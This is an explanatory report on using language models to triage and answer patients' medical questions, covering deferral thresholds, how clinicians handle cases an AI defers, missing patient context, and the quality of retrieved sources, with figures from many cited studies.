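Much of the problem with the urgent label is false alarms. Only 37 of the 300 messages were truly urgent, so a pair of models that agreed on "urgent" for 60 of them had to be wrong on at least 23. The prompt encouraged this by telling the models to choose the higher-risk label when unsure between two neighbouring ones. Someone who gets a clinician's attention within two days without needing it is not in much danger. But the four models, in their best settings, also labelled every emergency they missed "urgent", because they never rated a message two or more levels too low. A service that trusted agreement on that label would tell some patients with emergencies to wait a day or two.

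For the same reason, the mistakes in the self-care group were mild. Every message that the models wrongly agreed was self-care needed a routine visit, not urgent or emergency care. Zhou and Li conclude that a service could consider accepting agreement on self-care automatically, with audits, while people keep reviewing any message that either model rates as urgent or an emergency. This saves less work than the disagreement rates suggest, because if only agreed self-care is accepted automatically, software handles 16% to 25% of the messages and people still see the rest.

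The test included only 26 emergencies, and all four models are much weaker than today's. No clinician labelled the messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the labels, and the two researchers checked them and changed 38%. They labelled each message from its text alone, so two models that both called the headache question self-care would be counted as right. Disagreement between stronger models might not be any more useful, since the models in the nurse-conversation test described earlier agreed with each other more than with the reference.

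### Adding up the errors

To compare routing rules, researchers add the errors of the software to those of the clinicians:

system error = coverage × error on answered cases + (1 − coverage) × clinician error on deferred cases

In a hypothetical example with 1,000 questions, the model answers 800 and gets 2% wrong, which is 16 errors. Clinicians answer the other 200 and get 10% wrong, which is 20 errors. The system's total is 36 errors, or 3.6%. If something about the handover raises the clinicians' error rate to 15%, they make 30 errors and the total rises to 46, an increase of more than a quarter with no change to the software.

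Whether 36 is a good result depends on what the model would have done with the 200 cases it gave up.

| Errors the model would have made on the 200 | Total if the model answers everything | Total with deferral, clinicians at 10% | Total with deferral, clinicians at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, because the rule finds the hard cases | 76 | 36 | 46 |
| 4, because the rule picks cases at random | 20 | 36 | 46 |

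Deferral removes 40 errors with a good rule but adds 16 with a useless one, because the useless rule moves questions from a model that was nearly always right to clinicians who are right less often. In practice, the clinicians' error rate would also change. Chatrath and colleagues warn that reviewers see a selected set of cases after routing, and a stricter rule may leave them with harder ones. A hospital therefore cannot use its clinicians' average error rate across all questions in the formula.

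Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers get 90% of cases right, but did not measure this. Under this assumption, no cutoff could lift a system above 90%, because the model was less reliable than that even on the cases where it was most confident. When they raised the target from 76% to 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to people, but the researchers aimed five points above each target for safety, so the 85% target required a system to match its reviewers' assumed limit of 90%. They also calculated how accurate the reviewers need to be. At the 76% target, the Sonnet 5 arrangement works if reviewers are right on at least 67.7% of the cases they get, and the GPT-5.4 arrangement needs 80.5%. A hospital can check its own staff against such a figure before it buys a system.

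Deferring questions also takes reviewer time, which the error count doesn't include. At three minutes a case, the 200 deferred questions take ten hours. If deferral removes 40 errors, that is 15 minutes of clinician time per error removed. If the clinicians' error rate is 15%, deferral removes 30 errors, and the time rises to 20 minutes per error.

So far every error has counted the same, but a missed emergency matters more than a clumsy answer about cold remedies. Suppose the service considers deferring another 100 questions, the ones on which the model is least confident among those it now answers. The model makes 6 errors on them, 3 of which are missed emergencies. Clinicians would make 10 errors, of which only 1 is a missed emergency. If all errors count equally, the service should leave the cutoff where it is, because moving it raises the total from 36 errors to 40. If a missed emergency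 counts as much as ten ordinary errors, the model's weighted total on the batch is 33 (3 × 10 + 3) and the clinicians' is 19 (1 × 10 + 9), so the service should raise the cutoff and defer all 100. In this example, deferring is better when a missed emergency counts for more than three ordinary errors. Clinicians also need five hours to review the extra batch. If the service counts each hour of their time as one ordinary error, that threshold rises from 3 to 5.5.

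Someone has to choose these weights, and a developer who reports only the total number of errors has in effect weighted every error equally.

### How clinicians treat a deferred case

The clinician's error rate in the formula usually comes from clinicians working without AI. Researchers collect the clinicians' and the model's answers to the same cases separately, then calculate what would have happened if the model had withheld some of its answers. This assumes that clinicians perform the same on a case the model has deferred to them as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

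The study recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, nearly all in hospital medicine. Each read nine written cases, drawn from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous inability to breathe well enough. The common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have several at once or none of the three. In each case, the clinician decided whether to give the standard treatment for each cause, which is antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

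The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to two groups. One group of 125 saw an AI model's score from 0 to 100 for every cause, including the scores that were wrong. The other 134 saw the same scores, except that the researchers replaced some with the message "the model defers to you". The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong score. They also withheld some correct scores, about 11% of the total, because no real system would identify its own errors perfectly. Before starting, the clinicians in this group had to confirm that a deferral meant the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that they should judge for themselves.

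The results below cover only the decisions where the AI's score was wrong and the few where the researchers treated a correct score as wrong. They do not measure how well clinicians perform with AI in general.

| | No AI | AI score shown | AI score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
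| Treatment missed when needed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong scores clearly reduced accuracy, and withholding them recovered part of the loss. The remaining gap between 55% and 62% is not statistically significant, so the old assumption might still hold if accuracy were the only measure. The types of error are stronger evidence against it. When the AI deferred, clinicians returned to their normal rate of unnecessary treatment, but they missed needed treatment in 42% of cases instead of 31%. That increase was significant, and the rate was about as bad as when they saw the wrong scores. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment for these patients.

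The reason is uncertain. Clinicians may have taken a deferral as a hint that the condition was absent, despite the explanation they had just confirmed. Or the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other causes. For example, a clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure may settle on pneumonia and stop looking. Clinicians also rated cases with deferrals as slightly harder, at 1.27 on a four-point scale versus 1.17 without AI.

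Experience with AI may help clinicians handle deferrals. When the AI deferred, the rate of missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers ran no significance tests on these subgroups, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

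The clinician error rate on deferred cases in the formula therefore depends partly on the deferral itself. A simulation that used this experiment's no-AI figures would have predicted 31% missed treatment, which is 11 points too low. The worked example assumes a larger relative increase in error than this experiment found. Its error rate rises by half, from 10% to 15%, whereas in the experiment wrong decisions rose by about a fifth, from 38% to 45%, and missed treatment rose by about a third.

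This experiment was very different from a service that answers patients' questions. The clinicians read written cases about seriously ill hospital patients in an online survey that took about 20 minutes. The AI was a conventional prediction model that produced three scores from X-rays, laboratory results and vital signs, and wrote no text. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness or practice might explain some of the difference between them and the later cases, including part of the rise in missed treatment.

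Perhaps the most important difference is that the AI in Jabbour and colleagues' study deferred on part of a case while the rest of its output stayed visible. A nurse who receives a patient's message with nothing attached may behave much more like a clinician working alone. But many services would attach an AI summary or a provisional urgency level to save the nurse time, which is closer to what the study tested.

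### Who takes the case, and what happens when the queue is full

The burden of a three-minute review depends on who does it. The Rehman framework, which divides review between nurses and physicians by risk, gives a physician the final say on anything that affects urgency in the emergency department, the possible diagnoses of an unstable patient, or the discharge of someone who might get worse. Rehman and colleagues also ask vendors to state which outputs go to a nurse coordinator, a pharmacist, a social worker or a physician. In narrow fields, a specialist may be the best reviewer. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) suggests using the model's confidence to choose visits for specialist review in clinics where specialists cannot see every patient.

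Which clinician should receive a question depends on why the system deferred it. If the uncertainty is about a drug interaction, a pharmacist will probably settle it faster than a doctor. If it is about urgency, a triage nurse is better because the nurse can call the patient and ask. The message from the woman with the headache could be sent to either. A pharmacist who receives it as a question about ibuprofen may check her stomach, kidneys and other medicines and find no problem. A nurse who receives it as a question about a three-day headache has more reason to ask what else has happened lately. So the system should pass on its reason for deferring, although the Jabbour experiment gives some cause to worry about how clinicians will interpret it.

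Physicians' additional training did not protect them from that problem. In the same experiment, wrong AI scores lowered accuracy more among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (18 points) than among physicians (10 points), but when the AI withheld its scores, missed treatment rose about equally in both groups (10 and 11 points). These figures are also exploratory, but they don't suggest that sending every deferred case to a physician would solve the problem.

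Any of these people can run out of time. If the 1,000 questions in the example arrive each day, the 200 deferred ones need ten hours of review. One clinician working eight hours can review 160, which leaves 40 unreviewed each day. After five days, 200 questions are waiting, so a new question waits behind more than a full day's work.

Saketos and colleagues build the queue into the routing rule. Their system defers a question when the expected cost of a wrong answer is greater than the cost of adding one more case to the queue:

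chance that the model is wrong × cost of an error > cost of one more deferral

The right-hand side includes the reviewer's time and the delay to later cases, so it grows with the backlog. Suppose an error is normally 20 times as bad as a deferral. The system then defers whenever the model's chance of being right is below 95%. If a backlog makes a deferral twice as bad, the cutoff drops to 90%, and the model answers some questions that would have gone to a clinician when the queue was short. For a missed emergency that is normally 1,000 times as bad as a deferral, the same backlog moves the cutoff only from 99.9% to 99.8%. Weighting dangerous errors heavily therefore keeps the most serious cases going to clinicians on busy days, provided the system can identify those cases.

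Saketos and colleagues tested the rule with a small Qwen model on 50,000 medical exam questions. It did better than a rule that ignored the queue whenever experts could not clear each question before the next one arrived. When they could, no queue built up, so the two rules behaved the same way. In the simplified model of the clinic, experts are always right and every case carries the same penalty per unit of waiting time, whether it concerns a rash or chest pain. A real service would need to move urgent cases ahead in the queue.

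The queue in this model also has a fixed size. When it is full, the system cannot defer and releases the model's answer, however doubtful. This does no harm with exam questions, but a medical service that did the same would lose its safeguard when it was busiest. The alternative, holding the reply until a clinician is free, could make a patient with an emergency wait. Rehman and colleagues want vendors to state a response-time target for each escalated case and what happens when no human responds within it. One option is to pass the case to the next person on a list. A case with a red flag should not depend on the queue, and the system can tell the patient to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department while it alerts the clinician.

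## Checking what the patient has left out

A routing rule can use only the facts the system has, so a confidence cutoff could let a routine answer about ibuprofen reach the woman who gave birth nine days ago. Context screening should stop that answer by checking for facts the patient has not given, false assumptions in the question, and conflicts between the question and the medical record.

### How facts get lost between patient and chatbot

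The best evidence on missing facts comes from a randomised study of 1,298 members of the UK public, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Each participant played the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios. They had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups each consulted a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

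Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone were right about the course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

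Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below 94.9%, which suggests that some of the facts never reached them. Participants then often left the correct suggestion out of their final answer. Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Better questions from the chatbot could recover some of these facts, but they would not help a patient who gets the right suggestion and ignores it.

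The three models date from 2024 and are far behind today's, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with members of the public and current models. The participants also had every fact in front of them. Real patients may not know which facts matter, so they could leave out more, although people who are actually ill may try harder.

Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on each scenario did not predict how well real people had done. Most tests of newer models use simulated patients, so the models would probably do worse in real use than their test results suggest.

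Newer models still tend to give advice before they ask anything. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a July 2026 test of three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on four cases. Each case opened with a short message, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The exception was the chest pain case, where all three models started with emergency warnings and questions. The models were more likely to give advice first when the opening message sounded harmless, as the woman's question about ibuprofen does.

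The researchers then added a short instruction to ask the most important questions before advising. The number of replies giving early self-care advice fell from 9 to none, but the models still missed a decisive fact. In one case, a patient who was vomiting had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, which can lead to ketoacidosis. In a version where the simulated patient disclosed medical facts only in reply to questions, the diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. A scripted message then revealed the skipped insulin, and all the models recognised the danger. They had the medical knowledge but had not asked the question that would have led them to use it. The test had only four cases and one run per condition, so it cannot show how often this happens.

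Weilnhammer and colleagues avoided this problem in their psychiatric triage test by giving the chatbots every fact, in messages with a median length of 564 words. Few patients write that much, and the researchers call for tests in which the chatbot has to draw the facts out.

### Questions that start from a false assumption

Sometimes a patient gives plenty of detail but asks the wrong question. Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MedRedFlag*, collected 1,103 such questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians reply. They used GPT-5 to summarise the question each patient asked and the question the clinician in effect answered, and kept the pairs that differed because the clinician was correcting a misconception. In one example, a patient whose smart ring has shown a resting heart rate of 20 beats per minute asks about a chest examination. The clinician replies that the reading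 is almost certainly wrong, because someone with that heart rate would be unresponsive.

Sambara and colleagues checked whether a model's reply corrected the false assumption, and separately whether it answered the original question as if the assumption were true. A reply can do both, as GPT-5's did when a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin and has a red, injured toe asked how to remove a splinter. She needed to be seen in person immediately. GPT-5 warned her that infections develop quickly in diabetic feet and that she should not remove the splinter if the toe was red, but then gave her instructions for removing it. Across GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and three open models, replies often answered the original question even when the model had detected the false assumption.

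A screening program that only looks for a warning would pass the reply about the splinter, so the program also has to check whether the rest of the reply follows from the warning. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) had already documented this problem. It found that no leading model of the time corrected more than 30% of the false assumptions in its patient questions, and having several models discuss the case did not solve the problem.

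The woman with the headache says nothing false, but she asks as if the painkiller were the main risk, when her blood pressure matters more.

### Agents that act before asking

A connected medical record can supply facts the patient leaves out, but the system still has to find out what is happening now. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as primary-care assistants, each in conversations with 1,200 simulated patients. The assistant could see the patient's profile, including current medicines, but not why the patient had come. It could also book appointments, request refills and message the doctor. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on criteria clinicians had helped develop, and a score of 3 was a pass.

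On triage, the pass rate ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for Claude Opus 4.8. The most common fault was recommending a level of care without asking enough questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 94% of conversations on clinical safety but only 36% on triage. All ten models reliably escalated obvious emergencies but had more trouble with routine requests. For example, when asked for a refill for someone who takes several medicines and whose symptoms are getting worse, they tended to process it without asking about the symptoms.

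Triage scores also depended heavily on the simulated patient's manner. They were lowest with patients who were terse, sceptical or inclined to play down their symptoms. These patients volunteered the least, so they most needed good questions. GPT-5.5's average score differed by 0.79 points on the five-point scale between the best and worst personality types.

The pass rates depend on two AI judges, which were also among the models tested. Vatanparvar and colleagues had licensed clinicians score a sample of 75 conversations. On triage, the judges came within one point of the clinicians' average 84% of the time. They were also about half a point stricter, so clinicians might have passed more conversations.

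The benchmark also includes a small number of contradictory cases, such as a child with a disease that occurs only in older adults. A careful assistant would question the contradiction. The weaker models tended to answer as if the information made sense, and two of them scored about 0.7 points lower on safety than in ordinary cases. Stronger models often used the record well. GPT-5.5, for example, declined to help a patient with asthma get a beta-blocker, a heart drug that can narrow the airways.

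A conflict with the record is probably easier to detect than a missing fact, because the model already has both pieces of information. If the woman's record shows a delivery nine days ago, the system can compare it with her question, but if she gave birth at a hospital whose records the system cannot access, it has to ask her whether she has recently given birth.

### Whether to answer, ask or hand over

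Once a case looks incomplete, the system has to choose what to do next. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* reports an experiment on this choice, using 50 synthetic patients with 49 different conditions. The researchers presented each patient with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the facts revealed, which produced 200 states. They tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra on each state. The model could name a diagnosis from a fixed list, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician.

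The prompt did not indicate whether any of the case was still hidden, or how much, so the model had to judge from the medical facts alone. If it chose to ask, the researchers let it pick one question from a list of those whose answers were still hidden. It received the answer from the patient's file and then had to name a diagnosis or defer. The idea of letting models request missing information comes from MediQ, a 2024 benchmark. The new experiment adds deferring to a clinician as a separate option.

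| Model | Named a diagnosis | Asked | Deferred | Asked when nothing was left to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% | 50% |
| Gemini | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| GPT | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% | 2% |

(The last column covers only the 50 states with every fact revealed.)

At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. The models still disagreed in 37 of the 50 states where they had every fact. Different settings may explain some of the disagreement, since GPT ran with its reasoning turned off and the other two did not.

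The experiment shows that changing the model can change a clinic's workload. If 1,000 real questions followed the same pattern, GPT would send 255 to a clinician at the first step and Gemini would send 15. At three minutes per question, clinicians would spend almost 13 hours on the questions from GPT and 45 minutes on those from Gemini. The experiment cannot show which model behaved best, because nobody had labelled the right action for each state.

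Qwen asked for more information in 25 of the 50 cases where it already had all the available facts. It had no way to tell that these cases were complete, and asking is reasonable when a case is still unclear. But in a second version of the test, where Qwen could only name a diagnosis or abstain, it diagnosed 35 of the same 50 cases correctly. At least 10 of the 25 requests must therefore have been in cases it could diagnose without more information.

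The researchers also tested whether Qwen asked good questions. In the 105 states where it asked and something was still hidden, they compared the answer to its question with the answer to one picked at random from the same list. After its own question, Qwen named a diagnosis 71 times and was right 46 times (65%). After the random question, it named one 60 times and was right 40 times (67%). Its own questions therefore led to 11 more diagnoses, six right and five wrong, with about the same accuracy.

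The increase in readiness to diagnose is only borderline statistically significant, and the increase in correct diagnoses could easily be chance. In 24 of the 105 states, the randomly drawn question was the same as Qwen's. In the other 81, Qwen's question led to a better result 16 times and a worse one 16 times.

The paper concludes that finding useful information and recognising when there is enough of it are probably separate abilities. An answer can make the leading diagnosis look more likely without ruling out the alternatives. Suppose the chatbot asks the woman whether light hurts her eyes and she says yes. That fits migraine, so the model becomes more likely to answer, although it still has no information about the birth. The comparison was also demanding because every question on the list had an answer in that patient's file, so even a random question produced a real fact about the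 case. In an ordinary conversation, the model has no list and has to generate its own questions.

Adding the option to ask did not make Qwen clearly safer overall:

| Result in the 200 states | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

Qwen gave up 27 correct diagnoses and avoided only two wrong ones. Of the 92 states without a diagnosis, 67 were deferrals and 25 were requests that nobody could answer. Those requests fit neither side of the deferral formula. When all the facts were available, wrong diagnoses fell from nine to two, but half the cases ended in a pointless request. A real service would need a rule for when to stop asking questions and hand the case over. Otherwise, the patient could be left answering questions while a serious illness gets worse.

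Patients seem willing to answer questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, ran four studies with 163 people who asked about their own health. Participants valued being asked about their situation, even when the assistant's answer came several turns later. In a randomised, blinded comparison, they rated an assistant that sought context as more helpful and relevant than one that did not. These findings reflect participants' opinions of the conversations, and people can be pleased with a conversation that misses the decisive fact.

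### What a clinician can do about a gap

A clinician can write a list of required questions for each type of complaint, which also gives the system a clear stopping point. In the vomiting case, a general instruction to ask questions never brought out the patient's diabetes. A list for vomiting would address this by asking about diabetes and insulin.

The closest evidence comes from Vatanparvar and colleagues, who built a second version of their assistant with instructions to ask targeted screening questions before acting, even on administrative requests. The average triage score rose from 3.70 to 4.36 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 3.77 to 4.30 with Claude Sonnet 5. Switching between the two models made almost no difference. With the extra questions, Opus scored slightly lower on carrying out tasks and on conversation quality. The team had used the same benchmark to find the weaknesses it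 then fixed, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. The test also did not compare using a clinician's list for a particular complaint with using no list.

Unlike the telephone-guideline system of Janiszewski and colleagues, a required-question list needs to record "no" separately from "not asked". The system should not send an automated answer if any required question is marked "not asked".

Another option is for a nurse to rewrite the patient's question. The nurse could change "is ibuprofen safe for a headache?" to "what does a woman with a new headache nine days after giving birth need today?", but only after learning about the birth. Clinicians on the Reddit forum do something similar when they answer the question the patient should have asked. The evidence that rewriting would improve a model's answer is indirect. In the Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, the models did much better with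 the doctors' full write-ups than in conversations with the public, but the write-ups differed in both wording and completeness, so the study does not isolate the effect of rewriting.

The nurse can phone the patient to ask about anything left out. People can mention things on a call that they would not think to type, and the nurse can follow up a hesitant answer. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulation of psychiatric consultations, eight human experts scored 4.25 for interviewing, compared with 3.72 for the best of 12 models. The best models scored higher on diagnostic rigour, at 3.14 compared with the experts' 2.54. These results would fit an arrangement in which a clinician collects the facts and a model helps to interpret them, although the study did not test one. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis made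 after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one in 66 cases. Neither study involved phoning someone who had written to a chatbot.

If each call took ten minutes, the 200 deferred questions in the earlier worked example would need 33 hours of staff time instead of ten hours. A service could limit calls to cases where a required answer is missing and would change the urgency.

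Reading the chart is often quicker than a call and does not depend on what the patient remembers to mention. *PatientAgentBench* gives only indirect evidence for this check, because it tested what software did with a record, not what a clinician would have found in it. Its results suggest that access to a record is not enough, since every assistant had the patient's profile and many still acted without asking about current symptoms. A nurse who opens the woman's chart may see the delivery at once. If the chart shows no delivery, the woman may still have given birth somewhere else, and the nurse has to ask her.

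## Checking the sources and records the model is given

The other half of context screening is checking what the system retrieves, whether from a medical library or from the patient's record. If the system has found out that the woman with the headache gave birth nine days ago, it needs guidance that applies to her, and most general advice on headaches and ibuprofen does not. When medical experts checked the passages that a typical system had retrieved, fewer than a quarter contained anything the answer needed.

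### How a system finds its passages

A RAG system works in four steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the library's documents into passages, often about a paragraph long.
2. When a question arrives, a small model converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Every passage already has such a list, and software ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match the question's.
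3. The software selects the top few passages, perhaps 16, and adds them to the question.
4. The language model writes an answer, usually citing some of the passages and ignoring others.

A bad passage can reach the model at several points. Splitting a document can leave a dose in one passage and the warning about high blood pressure in the next. If the library contains an outdated guideline, ranking by similarity won't remove it, because the old version and its replacement use nearly the same words. Advice for the wrong population tends to get through at the ranking step. A general leaflet on headaches and ibuprofen matches the woman's question closely, while a page on postpartum pre-eclampsia, which is mostly about blood pressure and seizures, may rank far below it.

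*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of answers that drew on unsuitable sources. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and the model used them in its answer. In another case, GPT-4o named 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but had not examined its safety.

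### An expert check at every stage

Kim and colleagues had 18 medical students, residents and clinical fellows examine how such a system handled 200 questions. Half were questions that patients had asked doctors online, and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The system retrieved passages from research abstracts, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B each answered every question twice, once with the top 16 passages and once without any, which gave 800 answers.

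The evaluation relied on 1,924 "must-have statements", nearly ten per question, each a single fact that an adequate answer has to include. Physicians had already marked these for the patient questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o picked them out of expert explanations, and a medical student who checked a sample agreed with 81% of its choices. A passage on the right topic counted as relevant only if it fully or partly supported at least one must-have statement.

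By this standard, 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. On average, the passages for a question together supported 40.7% of its must-have statements. The average was 53.6% for patient questions and 27.8% for exam questions.

The models then lost more of it when they chose what to cite:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
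| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Must-have statements that the cited passages supported | 30.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers free of factual errors, without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Answers free of factual errors, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |
| Change in must-have content included, with retrieval | −0.3 points | −5.3 points |

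No retrieved passage matched 11% of GPT-4o's references or 35% of Llama's. The researchers looked up a sample of these references and could not confirm the existence of 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's.

The drop in error-free answers for GPT-4o was 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on what counted as a factual error. The link between passages and omissions is more informative, because it comes from comparing the same must-have statements with and without retrieval. When Llama had a supporting passage and cited it, the share of must-have content in its answers rose from 51.9% to 57.1%. When the search found no supporting passage, the share fell from 46.7% to 39.4%, because Llama left out some facts that it supplied when it answered from memory.

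In the case of the woman with the headache, a model given no source passages might mention that a headache after childbirth can be dangerous. If the same model gets 16 sound passages about ibuprofen, it may write only about ibuprofen.

### Two fixes, and why they help strong models less

Kim and colleagues then tried two fixes. To improve the search, they had the model first answer without retrieved passages, then used its reasoning as the search query instead of the patient's words. To remove irrelevant passages, they trained a small model on the experts' labels to judge whether a passage supported an answer, and passed on only the passages it accepted.

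They tested the combination on 2,374 exam-style questions and 1,278 clinical cases published in the medical journal *JAMA*. A revised version of the paper includes GPT-5.4. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval.

| Model | Exam questions, ordinary RAG | Exam questions, with both fixes | *JAMA* cases, ordinary RAG | *JAMA* cases, with both fixes |
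|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Both fixes contributed, and together they beat ordinary RAG for all nine models in the full exam test. But GPT-5.4 did best with no library, probably because a strong model already knows most of what is in textbooks and journals, so the passages add little and the bad ones still mislead it. Retrieval can help most with material a model cannot have learned, such as last month's guideline, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's record, but the benchmarks hardly cover such material.

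The fixes also left many errors in place. On a sample of the *JAMA* cases, 36% of the passages that Llama-3.1-8B cited were still irrelevant. Searching with the model's own reasoning fails when that reasoning starts with the wrong diagnosis. In one child's case, the reasoning started with parvovirus, so the search returned material on parvovirus but none on ehrlichiosis, the tick-borne infection the child had. Similarly, if the model's reasoning about the woman starts with a tension headache, the improved search will look for tension headaches. When dermatologists reviewed 40 real skin cases, the model's list of diagnoses lacked a serious or urgent one in six of them, whether it had used no retrieval, ordinary RAG or the improved version.

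### Finding the right sentences in a record

Models still have trouble picking out the sentences that matter in a patient's record, even though it is much smaller than a medical library and all of it concerns the right person. The main test of this skill is ArchEHR-QA, a competition (or "shared task") in which research teams work on the same data. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course*, built the data by matching questions from a public health forum to anonymised hospital notes. Reviewers marked each sentence of a note as essential to the answer, supplementary or not relevant.

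In one case, a patient asks why doctors recommended a procedure to clear a bile duct when medicine might have flushed it out. The sentence saying that stones and sludge were blocking the duct is essential, while the one saying that the hospital stopped an antibiotic is not relevant. An excerpt has about 26 sentences on average, of which between six and seven are essential.

Sentence selection is usually scored by F1, which is out of 100 and combines two measures: how many of the sentences a system chose are essential, and how many of the essential sentences it found. Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*, report that the best of 24 teams scored 58.8. The 2026 edition has 167 cases and scores sentence selection as a separate task, according to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026). Arvan, Haeri and colleagues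 (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, came third on that task with 62.9, using GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Their system missed a third of the essential sentences, and about four in ten of the sentences it chose were not essential. A real chart would be harder, since the organisers had already removed irrelevant paragraphs.

That team had the models draft several answers before deciding which sentences mattered. This resembles the improved search by Kim and colleagues and has the same weakness if the drafts are wrong. Some evidence does support drafting first. When Soni and Demner-Fushman tried different orders with three older models, writing first and adding citations afterwards worked best, and filtering the sentences by similarity to the question before writing worked worst. That poor result probably came more from the crude filter than from the order, because 20 of the 24 teams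 in 2025, including the winner, chose their evidence first.

An answer can also be faithful to the record and still cite the wrong part of it. *UIC at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Arvan, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) reports that a second model judged 82% of the claims in GPT-4o's answers to be supported by the record, but the citations scored only 51.6 when compared with the sentences experts had marked as essential. A clinician who follows a wrong citation to check a claim may not find the support there, even if it is two lines further down.

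The experts did not fully agree on what was essential either. A clinician who reviewed the first set of labels kept 77.1% of them, and a second reviewer kept 84.7% of the clinician's labels. Both mostly downgraded sentences previously labelled essential. These revisions moved the competition's top team under the preliminary labels from first place to twelfth, as its F1 fell from 60.5 to 50.1. A hospital that compares two products on a small set of labelled records could easily pick a different one if someone else labelled the records.

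ArchEHR-QA also treats the notes as true. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) points out that staff can copy a wrong diagnosis from one progress note to the next until it looks like confirmed history. A relevance check would not catch this error.

### Three places for an expert

Experts can choose the library in advance, label passages so that developers can train or test a filter, or approve the passages for each question before the model sees them. These tasks require very different amounts of work.

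**Choosing the library** can take little clinician time. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) used 25 acute-care guidelines from a London hospital, totalling 18,578 words. A clinician reading 250 words a minute could finish them in about 75 minutes, although checking each line against current evidence would take much longer. Nobody could read all 23.9 million research articles in the library that Kim and colleagues used. Clinicians have to repeat the review whenever guidance changes, but it adds no time per question.

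*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system designed for heart-failure patients in Toronto that combines triage with a small library, a single patient-education website that nurses already use. GPT-3.5-Turbo sorts each question by risk before any search. For a factual question, the system searches the site and replies with quotations from it. For a question about diet or self-care, it does the same but opens with advice to consult a professional. For a question about which drug to take, or anything urgent or outside the site's scope, it sends a fixed refusal without searching.

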